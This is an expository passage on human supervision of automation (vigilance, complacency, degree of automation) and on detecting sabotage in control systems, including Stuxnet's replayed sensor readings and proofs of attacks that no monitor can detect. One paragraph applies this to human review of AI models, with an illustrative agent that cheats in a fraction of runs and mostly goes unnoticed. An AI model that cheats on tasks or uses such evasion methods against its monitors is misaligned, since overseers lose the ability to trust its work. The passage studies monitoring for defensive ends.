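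A display helps only if it distinguishes between the behaviours that matter. Feary reports that experienced pilots predicted an autopilot's behaviour much better when its feedback matched what it was doing, and he warns against using the same sign for a function that is waiting to start and one that is already running. The operator also needs time to react. In Rushby's example, the display's capture window went blank when the function disarmed, but the captain moved the wheel a tenth of a second later, before anyone could have read the change and reacted. In such a case the designer has to change the machine's rules or require confirmation for any action that would cancel a limit.

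Users should also rehearse the changed cases, because these may not come up in ordinary work. A clerk who reads 100 invoices a day will see a one-in-2,000 case about once a month, and by then may have forgotten the announcement. Shepherd makes the same point about hazardous plants, where critical events are too rare and too dangerous to practise on the real equipment. He recommends simulators that can stop and replay a situation, and points out that a simulator need not look like the control room if it reproduces the task. For slow processes, where an action may take hours to have a visible effect, trainees need to practise choosing an action from the current readings.

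An instructor can check the result with Feary's technique of pausing the simulation and asking what will happen next. For example, the clerk would look at twenty invoices and mark the ones she expects the new version to misread before she sees its answers. If she marks only the handwritten ones, she is still using her mental model of the old version and needs more practice before she relies on the new one.

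## Relying on a person to notice a failure

Operators who know exactly what to expect can still miss a failure if they are attending to something else. On 29 December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 near Miami were trying to find out why a landing-gear light had not come on. They did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude, and the aircraft flew into the ground. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, cites the accident as an example of distraction by another task. She also reports Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992, in which the most common error in awareness was a failure to monitor, most often because of another task.

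### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers give operators a job that people do badly. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the rest. The operators must also watch the automatic system and step in, or call someone, if it goes wrong. They have to judge whether the system is working properly, even though the company installed it because it does the work better than they do.

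Bainbridge drew on Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, which had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that nobody can monitor for unlikely abnormalities by eye, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators will not keep checking an alarm that has worked for years. Some managers make operators write down readings at intervals to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

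An attentive operator may also be unable to tell whether a reading is right. In a batch process the correct temperature changes from minute to minute, so he needs special training or a special display to judge it. If a computer weighs more variables than he can, and faster, he cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. He can only decide whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, he has little basis for deciding even that, and Bainbridge calls his task impossible.

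She is right about an operator who has no independent check, but a result is often easier to check than to produce. A scheduling program may use hundreds of variables to calculate when to fill a tank, and an operator who could never reproduce the calculation can still see that the tank is about to overflow.

Several of her remedies change the machine. Automatic systems should fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse, and they should monitor the variables they control for unusual movements, because a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. Where a failure leaves only seconds to respond, the response must be automatic. If a reliable automatic response isn't possible and the consequences of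 failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

### Failures that are easy to miss

How often people miss a failure depends heavily on what it looks like. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews experiments on this question. In one of them (Vreuls et al., 1968), pilots supervised an autopilot during final approaches in a simulator. In some approaches the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, which the researchers called a passive failure. In others it made the aircraft drift by a quarter of a degree per second.

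| Autopilot failure | Missed | Average delay without a caution light |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 39 of 216 | 15.68 seconds |
| Slow drift | 5 of 216 | 7.15 seconds |

Pilots missed 18 per cent of the passive failures and 2 per cent of the drifts. When an autopilot fails on an aircraft that is already on course, the aircraft stays on course until something such as a gust disturbs it. Until then, the instruments show what they would show if the autopilot were working. An aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute loses about 180 feet in the 15.68 seconds that pilots took on average, which is a lot on final approach.

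Beringer and Harris (1997) found a similar pattern when they gave four kinds of malfunction to 24 pilots, whose experience ranged from 290 to 10,000 flight hours:

| Malfunction | Time to first response or recognition |
|---|---|
| Slow change of pitch, 0.2 degrees per second | 0.33 to 73.7 seconds |
| Slow drift of the attitude indicator | 12.7 to 263 seconds |
| Runaway pitch down | 3.6 to 15.8 seconds |
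| Runaway roll, 12 to 15 degrees per second | 1.09 to 4.88 seconds |

The fastest response to the slow change of pitch was probably a coincidence, since the aircraft had moved by less than a tenth of a degree. The longest delay, more than four minutes, came when the instrument itself was wrong. Some pilots took many times as long as others to respond to the slow malfunctions, so a designer who allows for the average delay will give many pilots too little time.

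### Whether controlling the machine helps

An operator who controls a machine by hand sees how it responds to his commands, which might help him notice a failure. But controlling the machine also takes attention that he could have spent on the instruments. Experiments in the 1970s supported both views.

Ephrath and Curry (1977) had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft with no view of the ground, in conditions ranging from no wind to gusts of 30 knots. The autopilot flew the lateral axis (left and right), the longitudinal axis (up and down), both or neither, and the pilots flew the rest by hand. Pilots took longer to detect a failure on an axis they were flying by hand. They missed some of those failures altogether, but never missed one on an axis the autopilot was flying.

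At the University of Illinois, Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens found the opposite over five years of experiments. Their participants used a cursor to follow a moving target on a screen. During the task, the experimenters changed how the cursor responded to the controls, for example so that holding the joystick to one side made the cursor speed up instead of moving steadily. Participants pressed a trigger when they noticed a change. They detected changes faster and more accurately when they controlled the cursor themselves than when they watched an automatic controller do it.

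Kessel and Wickens thought that people in control could feel the change through the hand. To test this, they compared a joystick that resisted movement with one that did not, and people were no worse at detecting the change without the resistance. People in control may instead have an advantage because they know the input. A person who has just pushed the joystick to the left knows what the cursor should do next, while someone who watches only the cursor has to guess what command it received. Similarly, the residual for the water heater distinguished a fault from a change of setting because its formula included the setting.

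William Rouse (1981) suggested how both results could be right. Controlling helps if it provides cues that directly reveal failures and the workload is low enough for the person to use those cues. Otherwise it only takes attention away from detection.

The Illinois results fit this well. Participants had one simple task, and a change in the rule immediately spoiled their control of the cursor. But a further experiment showed that the effect of workload depends on the kind of work. Wickens and Kessel (1980) added either mental arithmetic or a second tracking task. Arithmetic impaired detection only among people who were monitoring, and the second tracking task impaired it only among people in control. Controllers were still better at detection overall, so an extra task does not always cancel their advantage. To apply Rouse's rule, a designer has to ask whether the operator's other work competes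 with watching or with steering.

The landing experiment fits Rouse's explanation less neatly. Gusts increased the pilots' workload and delayed detection, as Rouse would expect. They also made the cues less clear, because a pilot who drifts off course in a gusty wind cannot easily tell whether the cause is a failure, the wind or his own steering. But detection times did not rise steadily with workload, and Ephrath and Curry concluded that flying by hand affected detection separately from the workload it imposed. Gawron probably made a slip in writing that workload rose as more of the flying was automatic, because that would contradict Rouse's explanation, which she goes on to call eminently plausible.

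Ephrath and Young (1981), cited by Bainbridge, found that manual control gave better overall performance when people had a single variable to manage, while an autopilot gave better performance in a cockpit simulator. An operator may therefore detect more failures in one simple machine by running it himself, but more in a busy control room by watching the automatic system.

### Complacency

Researchers call monitoring complacent when it becomes too lax because the operator assumes all is well. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* lists three conditions that most definitions share: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than he should, and performs worse as a result. The second condition requires a standard for how often an operator should check. Missing a fault does not prove that he fell short of that standard, because he may have checked often enough and missed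 the fault by chance.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine caught some of the system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the rest. The share the routine caught stayed constant for one group, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the other. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were detecting far fewer of its failures than people with the variable one.

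When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This partly contradicts Bainbridge's claim that people cannot watch for failures, and suggests that they start to miss failures when they have other tasks. But measuring a detection rate requires several failures, so these participants saw more in an afternoon than many plant operators see in a year. The result is therefore weak evidence that a person with no other task could watch a nearly perfect machine for months.

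In a later study that Gawron summarises, Parasuraman and other colleagues compared automatic and manual monitoring of engines. People who also had to steer and manage fuel detected 70 per cent of engine malfunctions when they did the engine task by hand, but under 40 per cent when automation did it. Pilots detected under 60 per cent with automation, so experience did not remove the problem. In another of the group's experiments, people detected fewer of the automation's failures the more reliable it was.

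The whole system may still have improved with automation, despite these figures. Suppose a person working alone finds 70 of 100 malfunctions and misses 30. If a routine catches 90 and the person finds 4 of the remaining 10, only 6 go unnoticed. If a better routine catches 99 and the person finds the last one only a fifth of the time, an average of 0.8 go unnoticed. But the person's contribution has shrunk from 4 malfunctions to 0.2. A designer who assumed that the person would still find 70 per cent of what the routine missed would have predicted 0.3 unnoticed malfunctions, less than half the actual average.

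The more consistently a machine behaves, the easier it is to recognise a malfunction from its outputs, but the less reason its operator has to look. Suppose a glance at a gauge takes 3 seconds and finding a malfunction early saves 10 minutes. Glancing saves time overall only if more than 1 in 200 glances reveals a malfunction. If only 1 in 1,000 does, an operator who stops looking gets more done, and on most days he sees no sign that he was wrong to stop. This habit is dangerous if a missed malfunction can kill someone.

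Experience cannot correct operators' overconfidence in a system when its failures are extremely rare. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure. A pilot who flies 20,000 hours in a career would see, on average, one such failure in 500 careers.

### Trust, personality and wandering attention

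Even an obvious failure does not always make people stop relying on a machine. Gawron describes experiments by Victor Riley in which students had to keep a marker on target while classifying characters as letters or numbers, a task they could leave to a computer. After the computer failed, as many students used it as before. In a follow-up with pilots, a third used the automation the whole time it was failing. Parasuraman and Riley call excessive reliance "misuse" and treat "disuse", the neglect of automation that would help, as a separate problem.

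Fifty per cent of Riley's students used the computer when they were busy, compared with 35 per cent under normal conditions. Sinaiko, whom Bainbridge quotes, had earlier observed the opposite. His operators let the computer assign tasks when they had little to do and overrode it when they were busy. Riley's task was trivial, whereas Sinaiko's operators may have felt that they could not risk a mistake by the computer when it mattered most. Designers cannot assume that people will rely more on automation when their workload is heavy.

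Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. Prinzel and colleagues (2001) gave 40 students a questionnaire on their attitudes to automation, including whether they thought cash machines save time. The higher-scoring half did worse at monitoring an automated system, but also at steering by hand. Scores on this questionnaire correlated at 0.71 with scores on another about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts, so the first may partly measure absent-mindedness instead of trust in machines.

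Attention can also drift for reasons unrelated to trust. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, an experiment from 2018, found that people's minds wandered as much with unreliable automation as with reliable automation, so warning operators that a machine is imperfect may not keep their minds on it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that both experts and beginners become complacent and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also concludes that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a decision aid's wrong advice or to overlook a problem that it has not flagged. This bias affects teams as well as individuals.

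### How much of the task to automate

Researchers use "degree of automation" to mean how much of a task is automated. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* illustrates this with three alarms. A master alarm indicates only that something is wrong, a more advanced one identifies the problem, and the most advanced one also recommends a response.

Many researchers believe that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea with their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, and used Kendall's tau to measure how well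 the two rankings agreed. Tau is the number of pairs of conditions that the rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1. Three conditions make three pairs, so if the rankings agree on two and disagree on one, tau is 1/3.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
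| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. Tau was 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for a general boundary. Performance after a breakdown also depends on how well people do the task by hand, not only on how soon they notice that they have to.

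Two experiments fit the idea that people should still carry out some actions themselves. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people benefited most when automation carried out their decisions, but they recovered worse from its failures. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), the computer found and identified targets, and pilots either kept or gave up the final decision to release a weapon. They responded faster to a monitoring task when they kept that decision.

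In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the meta-analysis offered little evidence about professional work. Only 4 of its 18 experiments tested people other than students, and one of those 4 gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Only one of the 4, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found that the degree of automation had no effect.

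The same researchers then tested the prediction in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews in a full nuclear control room simulator worked through operating procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. During each scenario, a relief valve stuck open. With more automation, the crews handled the failure no worse and were more aware of the situation, but their workload did not fall.

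Wickens and colleagues made five objections:

- The failed part was a valve in the plant, while the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself.
- The awareness questionnaire asked crews which plant readings were important, and someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The crews' own ratings did suggest that automation left them less involved.
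- Eight crews may be too few to reveal an effect.
- The experiment had no measure of normal performance to compare with performance after the failure.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. To answer the objection about numbers, they added data from two more scenarios and again found no effect on the crews' performance or response time, which weakens the objection considerably. With only eight crews, a comparison of two conditions would fail to show an effect about a third of the time if the standard deviation of the effect between crews equalled its average.

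The objection about the valve is harder to answer. A computer that guides a crew through a procedure may well help them deal with a stuck valve, and the experiment gives some reason to think it does no harm. But the experiment did not test whether crews would notice if the computer gave them a wrong step. An operator therefore needs to ask separately how automation affects whether crews notice faults in the plant and whether they notice faults in the automation.

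### Partly automated cars and AI output

In a partly automated car, the driver has to supervise while the car steers and controls its speed. Vasta and Biondi (2025) introduce their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, by noting that experiments on how this affects drivers have had conflicting results. Some found workloads at an unsuitable level, while others found them similar to those of manual driving. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on, and others did not. The flight simulation of 1993 suggests checking whether participants in such experiments had anything to do besides watch the road, as a driver with a telephone does.

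Carmakers try to check that drivers are paying attention, but inattentive drivers can pass these checks. Some cars measure the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, and *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024) reports that drivers hang objects on the wheel to imitate it. Eye tracking is harder to fool. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) reports that people supervising an automated task move their eyes differently when they turn away from the task than when they become less alert. A car that could tell these states apart might warn a driver who has turned away and tell one who has become less alert to take a break. But the direction of a driver's gaze is not enough by itself, because a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

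Someone who reviews an AI model's work often faces Bainbridge's problem in full, because the model writes faster than she can read and its work may draw on more knowledge of the subject than she has. If she reads 20 runs a day by the agent that cheats in 0.8 per cent of them, she will meet a case of cheating about every six working days. If she notices 40 per cent of these cases, a rate borrowed from the engine experiment only for illustration, she will find one about every sixteen working days. With a better model that cheats a tenth as often, she will find one about every 160 working days, even if her attention does not fade. She gets no feedback on the cases she misses, so reviewing carelessly would feel much the same to her as reviewing carefully.

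A reviewer can catch more errors by checking results where that is easier than following the work. Running a program's tests, or checking whether two of its outputs are related as they should be, may reveal an error that she would miss in the code. Where she can judge the work only by reading it, a company should measure how many errors she catches before treating her approval as strong evidence that nothing is wrong.

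### Comparing the remedies

Salient alerts have the most direct evidence supporting them. In the experiment by Vreuls and colleagues, pilots missed fewer failures when they had a caution light. Gawron reports from the wider literature on vigilance that people detect more signals when the signals are stronger or last longer. An alert works only for failures that its designer foresaw and its sensors can detect. It can also break, so Bainbridge suggests "alarms on alarms" where necessary. She warns, however, that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people.

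False alarms reduce the benefit, and they can easily outnumber real alarms when faults are rare. Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) had 39 maritime students diagnose disturbances on a simulated ship, some of which were false alarms. The false alarms made the students check the automated systems more often but solve problems more slowly, partly because they worked on one problem at a time. An occasional false alarm may therefore keep people alert but slow their response when several things go wrong.

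Displays of expected behaviour help operators know what a reading should be. Bainbridge suggests showing the target value or the permitted range beside the actual value. For a batch process, a computer can update the range as the batch proceeds. If the water heater's display showed predicted and measured temperatures as two lines, its operator would notice a gap between them sooner than a reading of 9 degrees that might be normal. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that cockpit displays should show what the automation is doing both when it fails and when it works as designed but still leads to danger. Feary found that pilots predicted an autopilot better when its feedback matched its behaviour, which supports this argument.

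Bainbridge acknowledges that a computer able to calculate the expected value can also compare it with the actual one and sound an alarm, and that an operator who does not expect a failure will not watch the display she suggests. The display is therefore more useful after something has drawn the operator's attention, when it helps him judge whether an alarm is real. The prediction should also come from a separate computer, since a fault in a shared one could shift the expected and actual values together. Bainbridge recommends wiring the instruments for the main plant readings directly to the sensors, so that they keep working if the computer fails.

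Periodic manual control keeps operators in practice and shows them how the machine responds. Bainbridge proposes a short period of it in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impossible. The Illinois experiments suggest that people will detect more failures during those periods, at least if the task is simple. The landing experiment suggests that they will detect fewer in a busy cockpit, so a pilot should choose a quiet stretch of flight. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discuss adaptive automation, a more flexible scheme that moves tasks between person and machine as conditions change. It might keep the benefits of automation with fewer of the drawbacks, but the operator also has to keep track of who is doing each task.

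A designer can also keep people involved without giving them control. In a second experiment, Kerstholt and Passenier gave 30 students one of two aids for diagnosing faults. One aid did the whole diagnosis automatically, and the other required the student to enter values from the affected systems. Both gave the same advice, but students with the automatic aid took more wrong actions. After the researchers removed the aids, the students who had entered values worked in a more structured way. This seems to conflict with Bainbridge's remark that operators can write down numbers without noticing them. The students may have paid attention because they needed their numbers to get an answer, whereas nobody uses most of the numbers in a log.

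Monitoring is hard because failures are rare, and inserting test failures makes them more frequent. Airport security services, for example, add false images of weapons to X-ray pictures of luggage and tell the screener afterwards that the image was a test. Research on vigilance supports this approach by showing that people detect a larger share of signals when signals are frequent. The 1993 experiment supports it indirectly, because people monitored better when the automation's reliability varied. However, Bainbridge warns against making the computer fail more often, because operators will stop trusting it. A test can avoid some of this loss of trust if it changes only a copy of the readings, leaves the real machine alone, and is revealed as a test as soon as the operator responds or the time runs out. The system must also cancel the test at once if a real fault occurs.

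Tests have to resemble the failures that matter. An operator who practises on sudden jumps may learn to spot them and still overlook a slow drift or an autopilot that has stopped without an alert. Tests should also come at unpredictable times, including the end of a night shift.

Inserted failures also let an employer measure how well monitoring works. If an operator finds 12 of 20 inserted failures, the best estimate of her detection rate is 60 per cent, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. A hundred tests with the same success rate would narrow the range to about 50 to 70 per cent. The employer can then add a caution light or a new display and see whether the rate rises.

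## Detecting tampering in physical control systems

The alarms and checks described so far are designed to detect faults that do not adapt to avoid detection, such as a worn heating element losing power. A saboteur can weaken the heater and also make the thermometer show 10 degrees. If he knows the reference model, he can choose false readings that keep the residual near zero. If he knows the threshold, he can keep his changes below it. The detection delays calculated for the heater do not apply to sabotage, because the calculation assumes that nobody has falsified the readings or chosen the size of the fault to avoid the alarm.

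*Attack models and scenarios for networked control systems* sorts adversaries by how much they know about a system, which signals they can read and which they can change. It illustrates several attacks with an experiment on four wirelessly controlled water tanks. Some attacks, such as the replay attack, need no knowledge of the system's model. In a replay attack, an adversary who can read and change the sensor signals records them during normal operation and plays them back while doing damage. In *TRUST Security Seminar*, the control engineer Sinopoli compares this to intruders who record a security camera's footage and replay it during a break-in.

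### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant ran its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. Each centrifuge has a thin rotor that normally spins at 63,000 revolutions a minute and can break if the gas pressure rises or the speed changes. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) studied Stuxnet's code and pictures of the plant, and worked out what the software's makers intended.

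The centrifuges failed so often that the plant had a protection system, which closed the valves around a failing centrifuge and let out excess gas. An early version of Stuxnet took over this system's controllers. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, then fed them in a loop to the operators' screens and the alarm software. Meanwhile, it closed valves so that gas kept entering the cascade but could not leave. The plant's own control program kept running, but it received only the recorded readings, and its commands had no effect.

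A version from 2009 changed the rotor speeds instead:

| Attack | What the centrifuges did | What a screen would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Valves | Gas pressure rose | The same 21 seconds of normal readings, repeated |
| High speed | Sped up to 84,600 revolutions a minute, for 15 minutes in all | Normal speed |
| Low speed, about a month later | Slowed to 120 revolutions a minute and sped up again, over 50 minutes | Normal speed |

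Analysts disagree about how the 2009 version kept the speed display normal. *Stuxnet Dossier*, by the security company Symantec, reports that it played recorded frequencies back to the monitoring software. According to Langner, this was unnecessary because the malware suspended the plant's control code. Nothing then updated the speeds stored in the controller's memory, so a display would have kept showing the values from before the attack. An unchanging number would not have looked odd, since the speed is normally constant.

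An operator who saw these normal readings learned nothing about the centrifuges. A normal reading is evidence that a machine is sound only if a damaged machine would probably give a different one. If an operator thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of sabotage, and the screen will look normal either way, a thousand normal readings should leave that estimate at 1 per cent. Extra sensors do not help if their signals pass through something the adversary controls. Langner found that the early version also had to corrupt the pressure sensors where gas entered and left the cascade, because their true readings would have set off an alarm.

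The plant's steadiness made the replay more convincing, because an operator has trouble telling old readings from new ones when they hardly vary. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that the early version started recording only after the valves had stayed unchanged for 300 snapshots in a row and most pressures were within the expected range. One phase of the attack could last about two hours, so the 21 seconds of recorded readings could repeat more than 300 times. This was a weakness, because real sensor noise does not repeat like that. A program that compared the last digits of the readings might have detected the loop, although a longer recording would have defeated such a check.

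Some signs of the sabotage did not pass through the controllers. Langner notes that experienced staff could have heard 164 rotors slow almost to a stop and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. Broken rotors were also a sign, but an ambiguous one. According to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, a report by the Institute for Science and International Security, as many as 10 per cent of the centrifuges could fail in a normal year. At that rate, a plant with 4,000 centrifuges would lose more than one a day without sabotage.

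The institute also reports a major problem that directly affected at least 11 cascades between November 2009 and late January 2010. Stuxnet may have caused it, but Langner warns that there is no information on how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the plant's problems in 2009 could have had another cause.

### When no monitor can detect the tampering

Stuxnet's makers hid their work from one particular set of screens and alarms. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked what an adversary could hide from any monitor at all. They describe a machine with two linear equations:

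*E* d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*

*y* = *Cx* + *Du*

*x* is the list of the machine's internal states and *y* the list of sensor readings. The symbol *u* now stands for whatever the adversary injects, rather than the heater's setting. This input changes the machine itself through *B* and falsifies the readings through *D*. The matrix *A* describes how the states affect one another, and *C* describes how the readings depend on them. The matrix *E* allows for relations that hold at every instant, for example that the water flowing into a pipe junction equals the water flowing out. The equations leave out the operator's own commands because a monitor can calculate their effect and subtract it.

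Pasqualetti and colleagues assume the worst about the adversary. He knows all the matrices, sees the full state at every moment and has unlimited computing power. They compare three kinds of monitor:

- A static monitor compares readings from the same moment and knows only *C*.
- A dynamic monitor also knows *E* and *A*, and follows the readings over time.
- An active monitor is a dynamic monitor that adds a test signal to the system.

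Subtracting one thermometer's reading from another's is a static check. It cannot detect any tampering that changes the machine but leaves the sensors accurate, because the readings at each moment still fit some possible state. If someone disconnects the water heater, two thermometers in the tank will still match as the water cools to room temperature. A dynamic monitor detects the tampering because the water is cooling at a setting that should keep it warm.

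But dynamic monitors also have a limit. They cannot detect tampering if the machine could have produced the same readings without it. In symbols, the tampering is undetectable exactly when there are two starting states *x*₁ and *x*₂ such that, at every time *t*,

*y*(*x*₁, *u*, *t*) = *y*(*x*₂, 0, *t*).

The left side gives the readings of a machine that starts in state *x*₁ under tampering *u*, and the right side gives the readings of a machine that starts in state *x*₂ without tampering. The starting states may differ because the monitor is not given the true one.

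Since the equations are linear, subtracting one side from the other gives *y*(*x*₁ − *x*₂, *u*, *t*) = 0. The tampering and the difference in starting state together move the internal states without changing any reading. Engineers call such movements the system's zero dynamics, and tampering is undetectable exactly when it excites only these dynamics. Ashby had shown that a machine's outputs never uniquely determine its internals. For linear systems, the zero dynamics describe which internal changes stay hidden.

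Undetectable attacks are possible in realistic models. Pasqualetti and colleagues found them in two standard models of power grids and in a model of a water network, where an adversary could steal water from a reservoir.

A defender can also use the result to determine when matching outputs can be trusted. In a companion paper, Pasqualetti and colleagues construct an observer whose residual stays at zero if and only if nobody is tampering. It needs no list of the parts under attack, but it requires that the adversary's access allows no undetectable attack, that the starting state is known, and that there is no noise. If the starting state is unknown, the observer begins with an error that decays over time, and tampering that fades at least as fast may go undetected.

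### A hidden state and a second sensor

Suppose the water heater feeds a second tank, in which water from the first replaces a fifth of the contents every minute. Let *T*₁ and *T*₂ be the two temperatures in degrees above the room. At the usual setting of 2, and leaving noise aside,

*T*₁(*k*+1) = 0.9*T*₁(*k*) + 1

*T*₂(*k*+1) = 0.2*T*₁(*k*) + 0.8*T*₂(*k*) + *a*(*k*)

*y*(*k*) = *T*₁(*k*).

The term *a* represents tampering with the second tank and is normally zero. When it is zero, both tanks settle at 10 degrees. The only thermometer is in the first tank.

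If a saboteur cools the second tank by 1 degree a minute, *a* is −1 and *T*₂ falls from 10 to 9, then to 8.2, and eventually to 5. The thermometer shows 10 throughout. *T*₂ does not appear in the equation for *T*₁ or in the equation for *y*, so nothing that happens in the second tank can affect the reading. The operator could not detect the cooling by recording the first tank's temperature for longer or by using a more accurate thermometer.

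A thermometer in the second tank solves the problem. The operator can now calculate another residual,

*T*₂(*k*+1) − 0.8*T*₂(*k*) − 0.2*T*₁(*k*),

which equals *a*. It drops from 0 to −1 in the first minute of the cooling. If the second tank is no noisier than the first, even a simple limit will nearly always catch this at once.

This works only if the saboteur cannot falsify the new reading too. To keep the second tank cold unnoticed, he now has to alter both the tank and its thermometer. The analysis by Pasqualetti and colleagues gives the smallest number of states and readings that a saboteur must be able to alter to escape detection, and a designer can try to make that number large.

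Finding out which reading is false takes more sensors than finding out that one of them is. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that a monitor can always identify up to *k* compromised parts only if no set of up to 2*k* parts allows an undetectable attack. Take several thermometers in the same tank, and a static monitor that only compares them:

| Thermometers | One false reading | Two false readings |
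|---|---|---|
| 2 | Detected, but not identified | Can escape detection |
| 3 | Identified | Detected, but not always identified |
| 5 | Identified | Identified |

With three thermometers, an adversary who controls two can make them agree with each other, so that the honest one looks wrong.

The table counts only thermometers that the adversary would have to falsify separately. If all five send their signals through one controller, he may only need to take over that controller. Wiring the main instruments directly to the sensors, which Bainbridge advised as protection against computer failure, therefore also helps against tampering. A separate cable is not enough if the adversary can reach the sensor. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, point out that someone can falsify a temperature by heating the air around the sensor,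 and that encrypting its signal does not prevent this. The readings of an instrument that measures something else, such as the heater's power consumption, would be harder to falsify in the same way.

### Secret test signals

Even without another sensor, an operator may be able to tell whether the readings are current. In 2009, Yilin Mo and Sinopoli proposed that the operator add a small random signal, known as a physical watermark, to the commands and look for its effect in the readings. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, developed methods of this kind for the systems operators use to supervise industrial plants. *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks* (Ahmed, 2022) explains that an attacker who does not know the signal can hardly imitate the system's true state.

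For the single-tank heater, the operator could toss a coin every minute, raising the setting from 2 to 2.4 for heads and lowering it to 1.6 for tails. The next temperature is 0.2 degrees higher after heads, and 0.2 degrees lower after tails, than it would have been at a setting of 2. He then calculates the residual as if the setting had stayed at 2. With genuine readings, the average residual is 0.4 degrees higher after heads than after tails. A recording from last week reflects last week's tosses, which are unrelated to today's, so the difference averages zero.

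An hour of readings is enough for a clear answer. If he raises an alarm whenever the difference is below 0.2 degrees, about one hour-long replay in 300 will go undetected, and false alarms will be much rarer.

The signal makes control a little worse. In this example it raises the standard deviation of the water's temperature from 0.46 to 0.65 degrees. A larger signal would expose a replay sooner but disturb the water more. In one of their simulations of water tanks under automatic control, Weerakkody and colleagues used a signal that made performance 30 per cent worse on a measure combining errors in the water levels with the effort of correcting them.

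Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that active monitors are no better than dynamic ones against a worst-case adversary, which seems to contradict all this. In a linear system, the readings are the sum of the effects of the tampering and the test signal *w*. If the tampering is undetectable without *w*, some untampered run gives the same readings. Adding the effect of *w* to both runs keeps their readings equal, so the adversary does not need to know *w*.

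In the two-tank example, the coin tosses would not help an operator whose only thermometer is in the first tank, because its reading responds to them correctly however cold the second tank is. An adversary who can alter that thermometer's signal can also hide a change in the first tank. He cools the water, calculates how much he has lowered its temperature, and adds that amount to the genuine reading. The altered reading still contains the effect of every toss.

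The two results assume that the adversary produces false readings in different ways. The test signal exposes an adversary who replaces the genuine readings with ones made without knowing the signal, as in a replay. It does not expose one who can use a model of the system to add a correction to the genuine readings. Pasqualetti and colleagues accept that a test signal can reveal a replay, and conclude that a replay is not the worst attack.

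For the single-tank heater, the two checks together would give these results:

| Situation | Average residual | Residual after heads minus residual after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0 | 0.4 |
| Heater loses 20 per cent of its power | −0.2 | 0.32 |
| Adversary replays old readings | 0 | 0 |
| Adversary cools the water and corrects the genuine reading | 0 | 0.4 |

A fault in the machine leaves most of the signal's effect in the readings, while a replay removes it. An operator can therefore use the second check to separate many faults from falsified readings. But a thermometer stuck at 10 degrees would give the same two zeros as a replay, so the result does not prove that anyone meant harm.

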